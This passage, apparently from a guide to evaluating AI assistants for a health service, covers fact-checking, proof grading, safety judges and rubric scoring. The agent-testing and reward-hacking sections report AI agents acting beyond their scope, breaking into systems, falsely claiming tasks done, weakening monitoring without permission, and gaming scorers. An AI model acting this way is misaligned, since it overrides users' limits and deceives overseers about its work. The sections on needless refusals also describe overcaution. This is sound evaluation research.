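In July 2026, Arena added an optional factuality setting to its text and search leaderboards. Its system looks claims up instead of relying on what a judge has learned:

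1. The system takes a random sample of comparisons from the site.
2. It splits each answer into atomic claims, which state one fact each, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A claim about the US president's age qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing a good job doesn't.
3. Search agents check every claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities with a set of verified claims, so that they match how often such claims are true.
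4. The system averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the difference into a fractional win.

The conversion uses the logistic function σ:

factuality result for A = σ((average for A − average for B) / *T*)

Arena chose the constant *T* so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. Suppose A's claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, and B's have 0.95 and 0.85. The averages are 0.70 and 0.90. If *T* is 0.2, A's result is σ(−1), or 0.27 of a win. (All these numbers are invented.)

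Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both kinds of result by minimizing a combined loss:

loss = (1 − *w*) × loss on human votes + *w* × loss on factuality results

It also adds a small penalty for extreme scores. The weight *w* is 25% by default. If there are only two assistants and each loss is averaged over its own comparisons, the best-fitting win rate is a weighted average of the two results. In the service's invented data, A won 60% of the votes but was more truthful in only 37% of the pairs. At a weight of 25%, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 54%, and its lead in score falls from 70 points to about 30.

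### What Arena found

Arena's system labeled over 2 million claims, more than 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 comparisons in Text Arena. Answers there contained an average of five claims, and the system judged 87% of those claims true. In Search Arena, where models can look things up, it judged 89% true.

Even when 87% of claims are true, many answers still contain a mistake. If every answer had five claims and each had an independent 13% chance of being false, about half of the answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

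Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. As the weight on factuality increased, most of the models with the highest preference scores lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Accuracy also varied slightly by subject. It was high in mathematics, reasonably high in medicine and lowest on legal and government questions.

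The correlation is based on each model's overall scores, so it doesn't show how often a voter chose the less accurate of two answers. It also has several possible causes. Voters may miss errors, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, or they may notice a small error and still prefer the more useful answer. Models that decline to answer also make no false claims but rarely win votes. Whatever the cause, the result is strong evidence that a high preference score can't replace a separate check of truthfulness.

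### Answers that make no claims

Arena's system found a checkable claim in at least one answer in 76% of Text Arena comparisons. Its treatment of the comparison depends on which answers make claims:

| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | Fractional win, from the difference in average probability |
| In one answer, true overall | Tie |
| In one answer, false overall | Loss for the answer with the claims |
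| In neither answer | None, though the human vote still counts |

An answer without claims can therefore never lose on factuality. Suppose a patient on lithium asks about ibuprofen. Assistant A correctly explains the interaction, and B says only "I can't help with medical questions." They tie on factuality. Arena relies on human votes to penalize B, which is reasonable when voters want an answer and can see that they didn't get one. It works less well when an answer looks complete but leaves out a crucial fact.

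### Testing the method

Like Bolton and colleagues' count of errors, the average ignores how severe each error is. An answer with nine correct statements and one fatal dose averages about 0.9, which is higher than the average of about 0.5 for an answer with one correct statement and one wrong brand name. A developer could also raise an assistant's average by having it add easy true statements such as "Ibuprofen is a painkiller."

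Splitting an answer into claims can remove the context that makes them true or false. "Adults can take ibuprofen for a headache" is generally correct, but it is bad advice for someone who has just mentioned a stomach ulcer. A health service would have to add the patient's situation to each claim before checking it.

Some false statements never reach the checkers because no web page could confirm or refute them. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model that claims to have run tests when it ran none. The system also doesn't assess whether a conclusion follows from the facts.

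Everything else depends on automated steps. If the system fails to extract a false claim, that claim is never checked. If the search agents rely on an inaccurate website, they may mark a false claim as true or a true one as false. Calibration corrects the probabilities on average, but they can still be too high for medicine and too low for mathematics. Arena doesn't report how often its checkers agree with human fact-checkers, or which models the checkers use. The choice of models matters when comparing companies, because a checker might make the same mistakes as the model it was built on and mark them as correct.

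According to the help page, the checking is also "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. For example, a strict checker could reject "Ibuprofen tablets contain 200 mg" because some contain 400 mg. The ranking is good evidence that preference and accuracy differ, but without figures on the checkers' errors, a small difference in factuality between two models is weak evidence that one is more truthful.

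### Right answers from unsound steps

Neither true claims nor a correct result guarantees good reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A legal answer can also reach the right verdict by applying a real law to facts that aren't in the case. Raters who check only the result would give both full marks.

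One remedy is to label each step. OpenAI's 2023 dataset PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. A reward model trained on such labels can estimate the probability that each step is correct, then multiply the probabilities to score the solution. For example, if four steps had probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95, the solution would score 0.51, and the problem would probably be in the third step.

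Multiplying the step probabilities puts long solutions at a disadvantage. A solution with twenty steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, scores only 0.67. Stopping at the first mistake saves raters time but leaves no record of whether the later steps are valid. A service that answers patients' questions may want to know about every mistake.

### Expert grading of proofs

Experts can also grade a complete argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect and explained why. Their guidelines specified how many gaps a correct proof could have. The judges could also comment on individual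 sentences.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the earlier formula linking rater agreement to a predictor's maximum accuracy gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Judges marked 43% of all the proofs as correct. If that share was the same among the proofs with two grades, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80.

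The true error rate could be higher, because both judges may miss the same subtle mistake. Most disagreements came from errors that one judge had missed, not from unclear instructions. Later in the project, judges saw a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts didn't change significantly, so the list probably didn't sway them towards those verdicts. But it may have made two judges agree more often by pointing them to the same flaws.

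The researchers also examined how often a right answer came with a valid proof. On one set of problems, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy when only the final answer counted. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. A grader therefore can't rely on a model to flag its weak arguments.

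### Language models as proof graders

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether language models could grade proofs in place of human judges. On 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Both rates are close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges, although that figure comes from a different set of proofs. Because about 5% of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them.

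Training a much smaller model on the human grades raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, and to 88.1% with a majority vote over five attempts. But the training and test proofs came from the same source, and the model did less well on other kinds of proof.

Seeing the official solution made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, so finding a flaw in an argument is apparently a different task from knowing the right answer. Three of the four models that graded one another's proofs were least accurate when grading their own. For example, o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the others'. This is another reason for the service not to use a judge from the same family as A or B.

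Comparing proofs worked better than scoring them one at a time. In a test of 60 problems, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then selected one. Judging each proof separately raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, while comparing the proofs in pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47%. The test was small, but a larger one also favored pairwise comparison.

### Agreement on everyday advice

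Mathematical proofs have unusually clear standards. Raters agree much less about the logic of personal advice, according to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), which tested ways to adapt advice to a user's values. In one scenario, a festival organizer has to choose between an exciting water-sports show and protecting a recovering coastline. To check that the adapted advice still made sense, the study had 52 people rate its logical quality on a scale from 1 to 5, collecting 549 ratings in total.

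The raters had detailed instructions to identify the recommendation and the reason for it, then check whether the reason used facts from the scenario, supported the recommendation and dealt with the main trade-off. They also had to avoid rewarding advice because they agreed with it. Even so, agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.101 between two human readers and 0.212 between an LLM judge and a human reader.

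The low figure may reflect more than differences in taste about logic. Most of the answers were reasonably good, with an average rating of 4.01, and kappa tends to be low when answers differ little in quality. The raters were also members of the public using a five-point scale, while the proof judges were experts making a yes-or-no decision. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap in agreement comes from the subject.

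The LLM judge's higher kappa also does not show that it assesses logic better than people do. A consistent judge can agree with one reader more than a second reader does, just as a good predictor of votes can. If kappa behaves like a correlation, a perfect measure of the readers' shared opinion would reach about √0.101, or 0.32, with a single reader, while the judge reached 0.21. The judge also gave lower logic scores to advice that favored personal goals such as achievement than to advice that favored other people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it was partly penalizing the values rather than the argument.

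Averages over many answers were more reliable. Human readers and the LLM judge ranked the three versions of the system in the same order, although the judge gave the most strongly personalized version a lower score (3.41) than people did (3.88).

To score single answers, the service would need many such readers. With *n* independent readers, the reliability of the average is:

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

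Here *r* is the reliability of one reader. If *r* is 0.101, the service needs about 21 readers per answer to reach a reliability of 0.70. Clearer questions and trained raters would probably cost less.

### What written reasoning can show

A competent rater can judge from the text of an answer whether the stated facts are true, whether each step follows from the earlier ones, whether the answer contradicts itself and whether it takes the patient's situation into account. These are all qualities of the written argument, and they don't show how the model arrived at its advice.

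A grader who sees only o3's invalid proofs can't tell how the model reached its correct answers. The flawed argument may have happened to lead to the right number, as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, or the model may have found the number in some way that it didn't write down.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong option and didn't mention the pattern. These were early models, but the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can omit something that changed the answer.

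A high score for reasoning quality is therefore evidence that the advice follows from the reasons given, but not that the assistant will reason the same way for the next patient. The service could test this by changing one fact and asking again. If A's stated reason for its advice is the patient's blood pressure, changing the blood pressure should change the advice. This test shows only which facts affect the answer, not what happens inside the model.

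### A procedure for the health service

The service's 600 answers would contain about 3,000 claims if they resemble those in Text Arena. At four minutes per claim (an invented figure), clinicians would need 200 hours to check them all, but only 20 hours for a sample of 300. The service could proceed as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims and adds any context they need, such as the patient's other medicines. A trained annotator compares 30 answers with their lists of claims to see what the model missed.
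2. An automated checker searches approved medical references and flags the claims that appear false.
3. Clinicians check random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims, with access to the references but not to the checker's verdict. They mark each claim as true, false or impossible to settle, and rate how much harm a false one could do.
4. For the reasoning score, a different group of raters sees the steps of each answer with the verified facts marked. For every step, they answer one question: "If the earlier statements were true, would this follow?"
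5. Two raters independently grade at least 10% of the claims and steps. A senior clinician reviews their disagreements, and the service rewrites any instruction that caused them.

The fourth step keeps one false fact from lowering both the truthfulness and reasoning scores. Suppose an answer says, "Ibuprofen lowers blood pressure, so it could add to the effect of your tablets." The first claim is false and should reduce the truthfulness score, but it should not reduce the reasoning score, because the conclusion would follow if the claim were true.

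Checking the unflagged claims matters because the checker will miss some errors. Suppose it flags 200 of A's 1,500 claims. Clinicians check 50 of these and find that 30 are false, or 60%. They also check 100 of the 1,300 unflagged claims and find 3 false ones (all invented numbers). The estimated number of false claims is:

200 × 0.60 + 1,300 × 0.03 = 159

That is 10.6% of A's claims, compared with 13.3% if the service had just counted the flags. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 8.5%, or 13 to 110 missed errors. If the clinicians have time to check more claims, they should take most from that group, then repeat the calculation for B and report harmful errors separately from trivial ones.

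## Scoring safety and completeness

Raters can see the claim or step of reasoning they are checking, but safety and completeness depend partly on things they may not see. An assistant might give dangerous advice once in a thousand answers, so someone who reads a few hundred may never come across it. A missing warning is also easy to overlook, because the answer can seem fine to anyone who doesn't already know the warning belongs there.

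### What a clean record rules out

Suppose clinicians check all 300 of assistant A's answers and find none that are dangerous. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So even with a clean record, up to about 1% of answers could be dangerous. If the service answers 50,000 questions a year (an invented figure), that would mean 500 dangerous answers. The highest rate that a clean record can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the clinicians would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding a dangerous one.

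This calculation assumes that clinicians recognize every dangerous answer. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of what patients will ask.

Comparing A with B on the same questions doesn't solve the problem, since most such comparisons end in a tie, as about 95% of PRIMEAPE's safety comparisons did. If A gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions and B three times, there is a 30% chance that neither gives one in 300 test questions, and the service would see no difference between them.

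### Questions chosen to provoke failures

Evaluators can find more failures by asking questions that are likely to cause them. A health service could ask about drug interactions, overdoses, pregnancy and chest pain, and mention the important detail only in passing, as a patient might.

Suppose A gives dangerous answers to 12 of 300 such questions (4%) and B to 30 (10%); these numbers are invented. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the service has good evidence that A is safer on these topics. A's overall failure rate on the website depends partly on how often patients ask such questions. If 5% of their questions are of this kind, A's failures on them amount to 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2% of all its answers. A's clean record on ordinary questions is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on the rest, so the service needs both sets of questions.

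Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, show how much the choice of situations matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the limits of what the agents could do. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

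Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

Neither result measures how likely an incident is in ordinary use. AISI chose conditions that made incidents more likely. About 98% of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in was hardly possible in them. All four incidents occurred in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic also used Claude to look for Claude's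 own misconduct, so an outside review would be stronger evidence that nothing else happened.

### Severity scales and expert review

Many evaluators also grade severity because a count of unsafe answers ignores it. ODCV-Bench puts agents in 40 scenarios where meeting a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. It scores the severity of each agent's misconduct from 0 to 5 and counts scores of 3 or more as misaligned. It reports the share of scenarios with misaligned behavior and the average severity.

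Average severity alone can mislead. An agent that scores 5 in one of 40 scenarios and 0 in the rest has the same average, 0.125, as an agent with five minor lapses that each score 1. But the share of misaligned scenarios is 2.5% for the first agent and 0% for the second.

People without medical training often can't judge how severe a problem in health advice is. The service could have two clinicians rate each targeted answer independently and send it to a third if either gives it 3 or more. It shouldn't average the first two ratings, because if one clinician notices a drug interaction and gives a 5 while the other misses it and gives a 0, the average of 2.5 looks harmless. Clinicians can't settle every disagreement, since groups of people also differ in what they find offensive or acceptable.

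Averaging several safety dimensions can also hide changes. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about topics such as panic attacks, grief and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times per model, producing 2,100 replies. An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

| Score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
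|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection (30% of the total) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety (20% of the total) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six dimensions | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The small rise in the total score was not statistically significant, but newer models were significantly better at recognizing a crisis and significantly worse at avoiding advice they shouldn't give. Averaging over a whole conversation also hid the points where a model scored worst. When a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The scores come from the researchers' own commercial judge, so clinicians should confirm them before anyone uses them to choose a model for patients.

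### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

An overall vote combines safety with helpfulness, so a safety fault in one model can cancel out a helpfulness fault in the other. Suppose raters compare A and B on 100 questions (again with invented numbers). On 10 of them, A gives dangerous advice and B wins. On another 10, B refuses to answer a harmless question and A wins. A and B each win 40 of the remaining 80. Both finish with 50 wins, and these totals don't show A's dangerous advice or B's unnecessary refusals.

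Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected separate judgments to avoid this problem:

1. They took questions that people had written to provoke an assistant into harmful replies. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, wrote several answers to each.
2. Raters read each question and answer together and checked for 14 kinds of harm, such as self-harm, privacy violations and child abuse. They labeled the answer safe only if it posed no risk of any kind.
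3. Raters then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. On harmlessness, every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one.

Reading the question and answer together matters because a good answer can reduce the risk in a dangerous question. If someone asks which pills are deadliest, an answer that urges them to call a crisis line can be safe even though the question is alarming.

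Raters rank helpfulness without considering harm. Accurate, detailed instructions for making an illegal drug would count as both very helpful and extremely harmful. If a single vote covered both, some raters might favor the response for its detail while others marked it down for its danger.

The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels on about 100,000 different answers, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe". Raters agreed on the label 81.7% of the time. With this mix of labels, chance agreement would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.63. Raters agreed only 62.4% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.9% on which was less harmful, where chance agreement would be 50%. They probably found it hard to rank two answers that were both safe or both unsafe.

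Separate labels also help researchers find answers that are safe but useless. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that a classifier labeled 19% of the BeaverTails answers that raters had considered harmless as unhelpful. The 19% figure is rough, partly because the paper puts the share of harmless answers at 55%, while Ji and colleagues report about 45%.

An unhelpful answer to a provocative question may be the right one, so BeaverTails isn't a good test for needless refusals. The service would need harmless questions that look risky, such as "How many paracetamol tablets can I take in a day?" It could then report two rates for each assistant: how often it refuses these questions and how often it gives dangerous answers to the targeted ones. Reporting both would reveal an assistant that avoids dangerous answers by refusing everything.

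### LLM judges and apologies

Expert review is expensive, so evaluators often use LLM judges for safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether superficial wording could mislead these judges. Specialist safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Various models responded to the prompts, producing 2,303 pairs of answers, and three people judged which answer in each pair was safer. Eleven LLM judges from five model families then compared the answers.

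The researchers altered answers without making them safer. In one version, they put an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond before the harmful answer, which they left in place. In others, they added a fake source, added an offer of further help, or had a language model reword the answer at greater length. They used the altered answers in two tests.

The first test compared each answer with a copy that included an apology. The two were equally safe, so a good judge should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference (the copy's share of wins minus the original's) of up to 98%. Another judge, Command R, had a net preference of 49% against apologies, while the larger Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

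The second test compared answers from two different models, which is closer to how people use judges. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The 98% figure is therefore a worst case, in which the answers are nearly identical and even a slight preference can decide the verdict. But a 15-point change can still raise a win rate from 45% to 60% and make the less safe assistant look safer. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

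Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge may treat apologies as a sign of safety. Checking the judge against human votes may not expose this, because if most of the safe answers in the test set contain an apology, the judge can match the raters by relying on apologies alone. The judges matched the majority of raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. The judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to mislead.

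A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single judges but still sensitive to apologies and answer order. The researchers suggest asking a judge narrower questions, such as whether the answer contains misinformation. The service could ask, "Does the answer tell a patient on lithium to take ibuprofen?"

All eleven judges are older models, and newer ones may be less easily misled. The service can check by adding an apology to 50 answers that clinicians have rated dangerous. If the judge scores the answers as safer with the apology, it isn't ready to replace any clinicians.

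### Why text ratings miss what agents do

If an assistant can change a patient's record or send a message to a clinic, it can cause harm without mentioning it in its replies. In Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. In one case, described in The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, a researcher repeatedly told an agent called Ash to delete an email, but Ash didn't have the tools to do it. Ash reset its own email program and reported that it had solved the problem, though the email was still in the online mailbox.

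A rater who read only Ash's final message might have scored it as complete and safe. To catch the failure, the rater would need to check the mailbox or the log of Ash's commands. Scoring an agent therefore means scoring the state of the system before and after the task, and every action in between.

False reports like this also occur in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used LLM judges to examine 8,600 real transcripts from programming agents. In a public dataset of such sessions, agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of cases, for example by declaring unfinished work done. In 1.9%, they seriously weakened a monitoring or review process without permission.

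*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found a much higher rate, with agents exceeding the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That figure seems to include any overstep in a test, while the lower ones cover only severe cases in ordinary use, so they don't contradict each other.

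### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena launched its Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and draws on about 90,000 sessions of people's own work with agents. Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored near the top, and Arena reports that alignment has improved from one generation to the next. But even the best models fail in serious ways. Arena's examples include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that they hadn't.

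Arena's general agent ranking can miss such failures. When it launched in June 2026, Arena (2026) based it on five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the agent successfully follows corrections
- how quickly it recovers from failed commands
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

The first three depend on the user's reactions. Someone who doesn't notice a deleted file may press "approve" and thank the agent. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses similar signals and leaves alignment to a separate ranking, so a buyer should look at both.

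The index is large enough to measure common failures. If the sessions are spread evenly, each model has about 3,300, and a model that fails in 1.8% of them will have about 60 failures. The 95% interval would run from roughly 1.4% to 2.3%, which is narrow enough to distinguish that model from one that fails 4% of the time but not from one that fails 2.1% of the time. For a model with no failures, the upper bound would be about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. A hospital might need a much lower rate for an action such as changing a prescription.

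The sessions also come from people who chose to use Arena's site, who are more likely to ask for help with code than to connect an agent to a hospital's records. Because Arena runs the platform, defines the failures and publishes the ranking, outside reviewers need to check a sample of sessions, including some that Arena counted as free of failures. Without these checks, a model could score well because its misconduct is harder to detect.

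Combining many behaviors into one index makes the most sense if they tend to occur together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one aspect of alignment usually did well on others. Self-preservation was the exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment overall. An index can therefore be a reasonable summary, but a buyer worried about one particular failure should look at its rate separately.

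### HealthBench's point rubrics

A rater can judge completeness more consistently with a written list of what the answer should contain. HealthBench is the best-known example in medicine. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Its 5,000 health conversations cover seven themes. Physicians wrote the criteria, which are grouped under accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and following instructions.

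Each criterion has points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is:

score = points earned / maximum positive points

Suppose a patient who takes lithium asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and the rubric has four criteria (an invented example):

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
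|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a harmful level | 10 | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | 5 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms of too much lithium that need urgent care | 5 | No |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen is fine without medical advice | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.35. Negative criteria don't count towards the maximum, so an answer that met only the −8-point criterion would score −0.4.

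Because all the points go into one sum, good content can make up for dangerous content. If the answer also listed the symptoms, it would score 12/20, or 0.60. A short answer with only the warning and no dangerous advice would score lower, at 0.50. The service should therefore reject any answer that meets a severe negative criterion, whatever its total, or report those criteria separately.

The sum also depends heavily on a few decisions by the grading model. If it overlooked the dangerous sentence in the example, the score would rise from 0.35 to 0.75. A grader that judges 95% of criteria correctly could still miss most dangerous statements, because they are rare. Clinicians should check a sample of its decisions and calculate its accuracy on negative criteria separately.

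According to the survey, the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were still a third lower than their averages. They also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Worst-case scores matter because a patient sees only one answer, which may not be typical. If an assistant includes an essential warning 95% of the time, it has a 56% chance of omitting the warning at least once in 16 attempts at the same question.

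### Completeness and length

Without a list, raters may use length to judge completeness, although extra words can repeat points or add facts that don't matter.

With a list of required items, raters can separate useful content from padding. Suppose clinicians agree that an answer should contain 10 items, and a rater splits each answer into statements and marks each statement as required, useful or irrelevant. The table shows three invented answers.

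| Answer | Statements | Required items covered | Irrelevant statements | Completeness | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Short with padding | 18 | 6 of 10 | 9 | 60% | 50% |
| Full | 18 | 9 of 10 | 2 | 90% | 11% |

The second and third answers are equally long, but only the third is more complete than the short one. A statistical adjustment for length, such as style control, can't distinguish them because it uses only their lengths.

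The irrelevant share is useful because a checklist that only adds points rewards an assistant for including as much as possible. An answer with 30 warnings may cover all 10 required items, but a worried patient could miss the one that says to call an ambulance. If the service wants a single number, it could subtract half the irrelevant share from completeness. The three answers would then score 0.60, 0.35 and 0.84. Subtracting half is a judgment about how much padding harms patients, so the service should also publish completeness and the irrelevant share separately.

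The service can test whether its raters follow the list by replacing a required item in an output with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If they do, the completeness score should fall.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results suggest that length affects LLM judges less when the content stays the same. Rewording one model's answers to make them longer changed that model's safety win rate by less than 2.5 points. Judges that prefer longer answers in other tests may therefore be responding partly to extra content. But this experiment measured safety, and a judge of completeness could behave differently.

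Completeness applies to agents' tasks as well as to answers. When a user asks for several things, agents on Arena's platform usually address all of them. The most common fault is leaving one unfinished. Less often, the agent presents unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "Bluffing". A rater should therefore check the finished files for each requested part and ignore the agent's summary.

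### Who decides what an answer must contain

Clinicians are the obvious people to write the list, but one clinician will forget things. If two write lists independently, the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. Suppose the first lists 8 items and the second 6, and 4 appear on both lists (invented numbers). The second clinician found 4 of the first one's 8 items, or half. If she also found half of all the items that matter, there are 12 in total:

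8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together, the clinicians have 10 different items, so about 2 are probably missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The method assumes each clinician is equally likely to think of any item. In practice, both will think of the obvious ones and may overlook the same unusual ones, so the true number is probably higher.

Both clinicians may also leave out things that patients care about, such as whether a painkiller will make them too sleepy to drive or what it costs. The service could ask patients what they still wanted to know after reading an answer. Clinicians should have the final say on which warnings are essential, but they have no special authority over which practical details are useful. Where the two groups disagree, the service can mark an item as optional and leave it out of the completeness score.

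Even a good list can be wrong for a particular patient. For example, a warning about asthma is essential for someone who has it but may be unnecessary for others. HealthBench gives each conversation its own criteria, which is more accurate than using one list for all questions about ibuprofen but takes much more work. Requirements also change when medical guidelines do, and they vary by country because emergency numbers and over-the-counter medicines differ.

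Sometimes the best response is a question. If a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?", an assistant might reply, "Which tablets do you take?" This reply would score close to zero on a checklist of warnings, while an answer that assumes the tablets are for blood pressure might score well and mislead someone who takes lithium. The checklist should give credit for asking when the answer depends on missing information, and raters should then score the whole conversation.

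No list can cover every good idea or serious omission in advance, so the service should give clinicians a space to record anything important that is missing. If several clinicians add the same item, the service should add it to the list and must then rescore A's and B's earlier answers so that both assistants are judged by the same requirements.

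## When models are tuned to the score

So far, the health information service has used its scores only to compare A and B. The company that makes A could also use them to change the assistant, either by showing patients the highest-scoring of several answers or by training the assistant to write answers that score well. Both methods improve the answers up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

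### Why harder selection makes errors matter more

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score, like a human rating, as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Best-of-*n* selection picks the answer with the highest score, so the chosen answer tends to be better than average but also overrated by the judge.

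Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 point (invented values). The best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, with half of that from quality and half from error. The best-scoring of 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above average, split the same way. Under these assumptions, quality still rises, but only half as fast as the score.

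Quality falls when the scorer's largest errors occur on bad answers. Suppose one answer in 100 cites an invented study, and the scorer gives it so many extra points that it always beats the others. Its real quality is 1 point below average. The scorer judges all other answers perfectly, and their quality has a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner cites an invented study | Average quality of the winner |
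|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.3 |
| 400 | 98% | −0.9 |

A test on a few dozen ordinary answers could easily miss this flaw, but a search through 400 answers will nearly always find it. Training an assistant on the scores has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so a rare fault can become frequent.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

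To measure overoptimization directly, researchers would need new human votes at every stage of tuning, which is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people:

1. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), scored pairs of answers. The researchers labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, for 100,000 pairs.
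2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate these choices.
3. They used only an imitation's scores to select answers or train an assistant.
4. The gold model then scored the results.

The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

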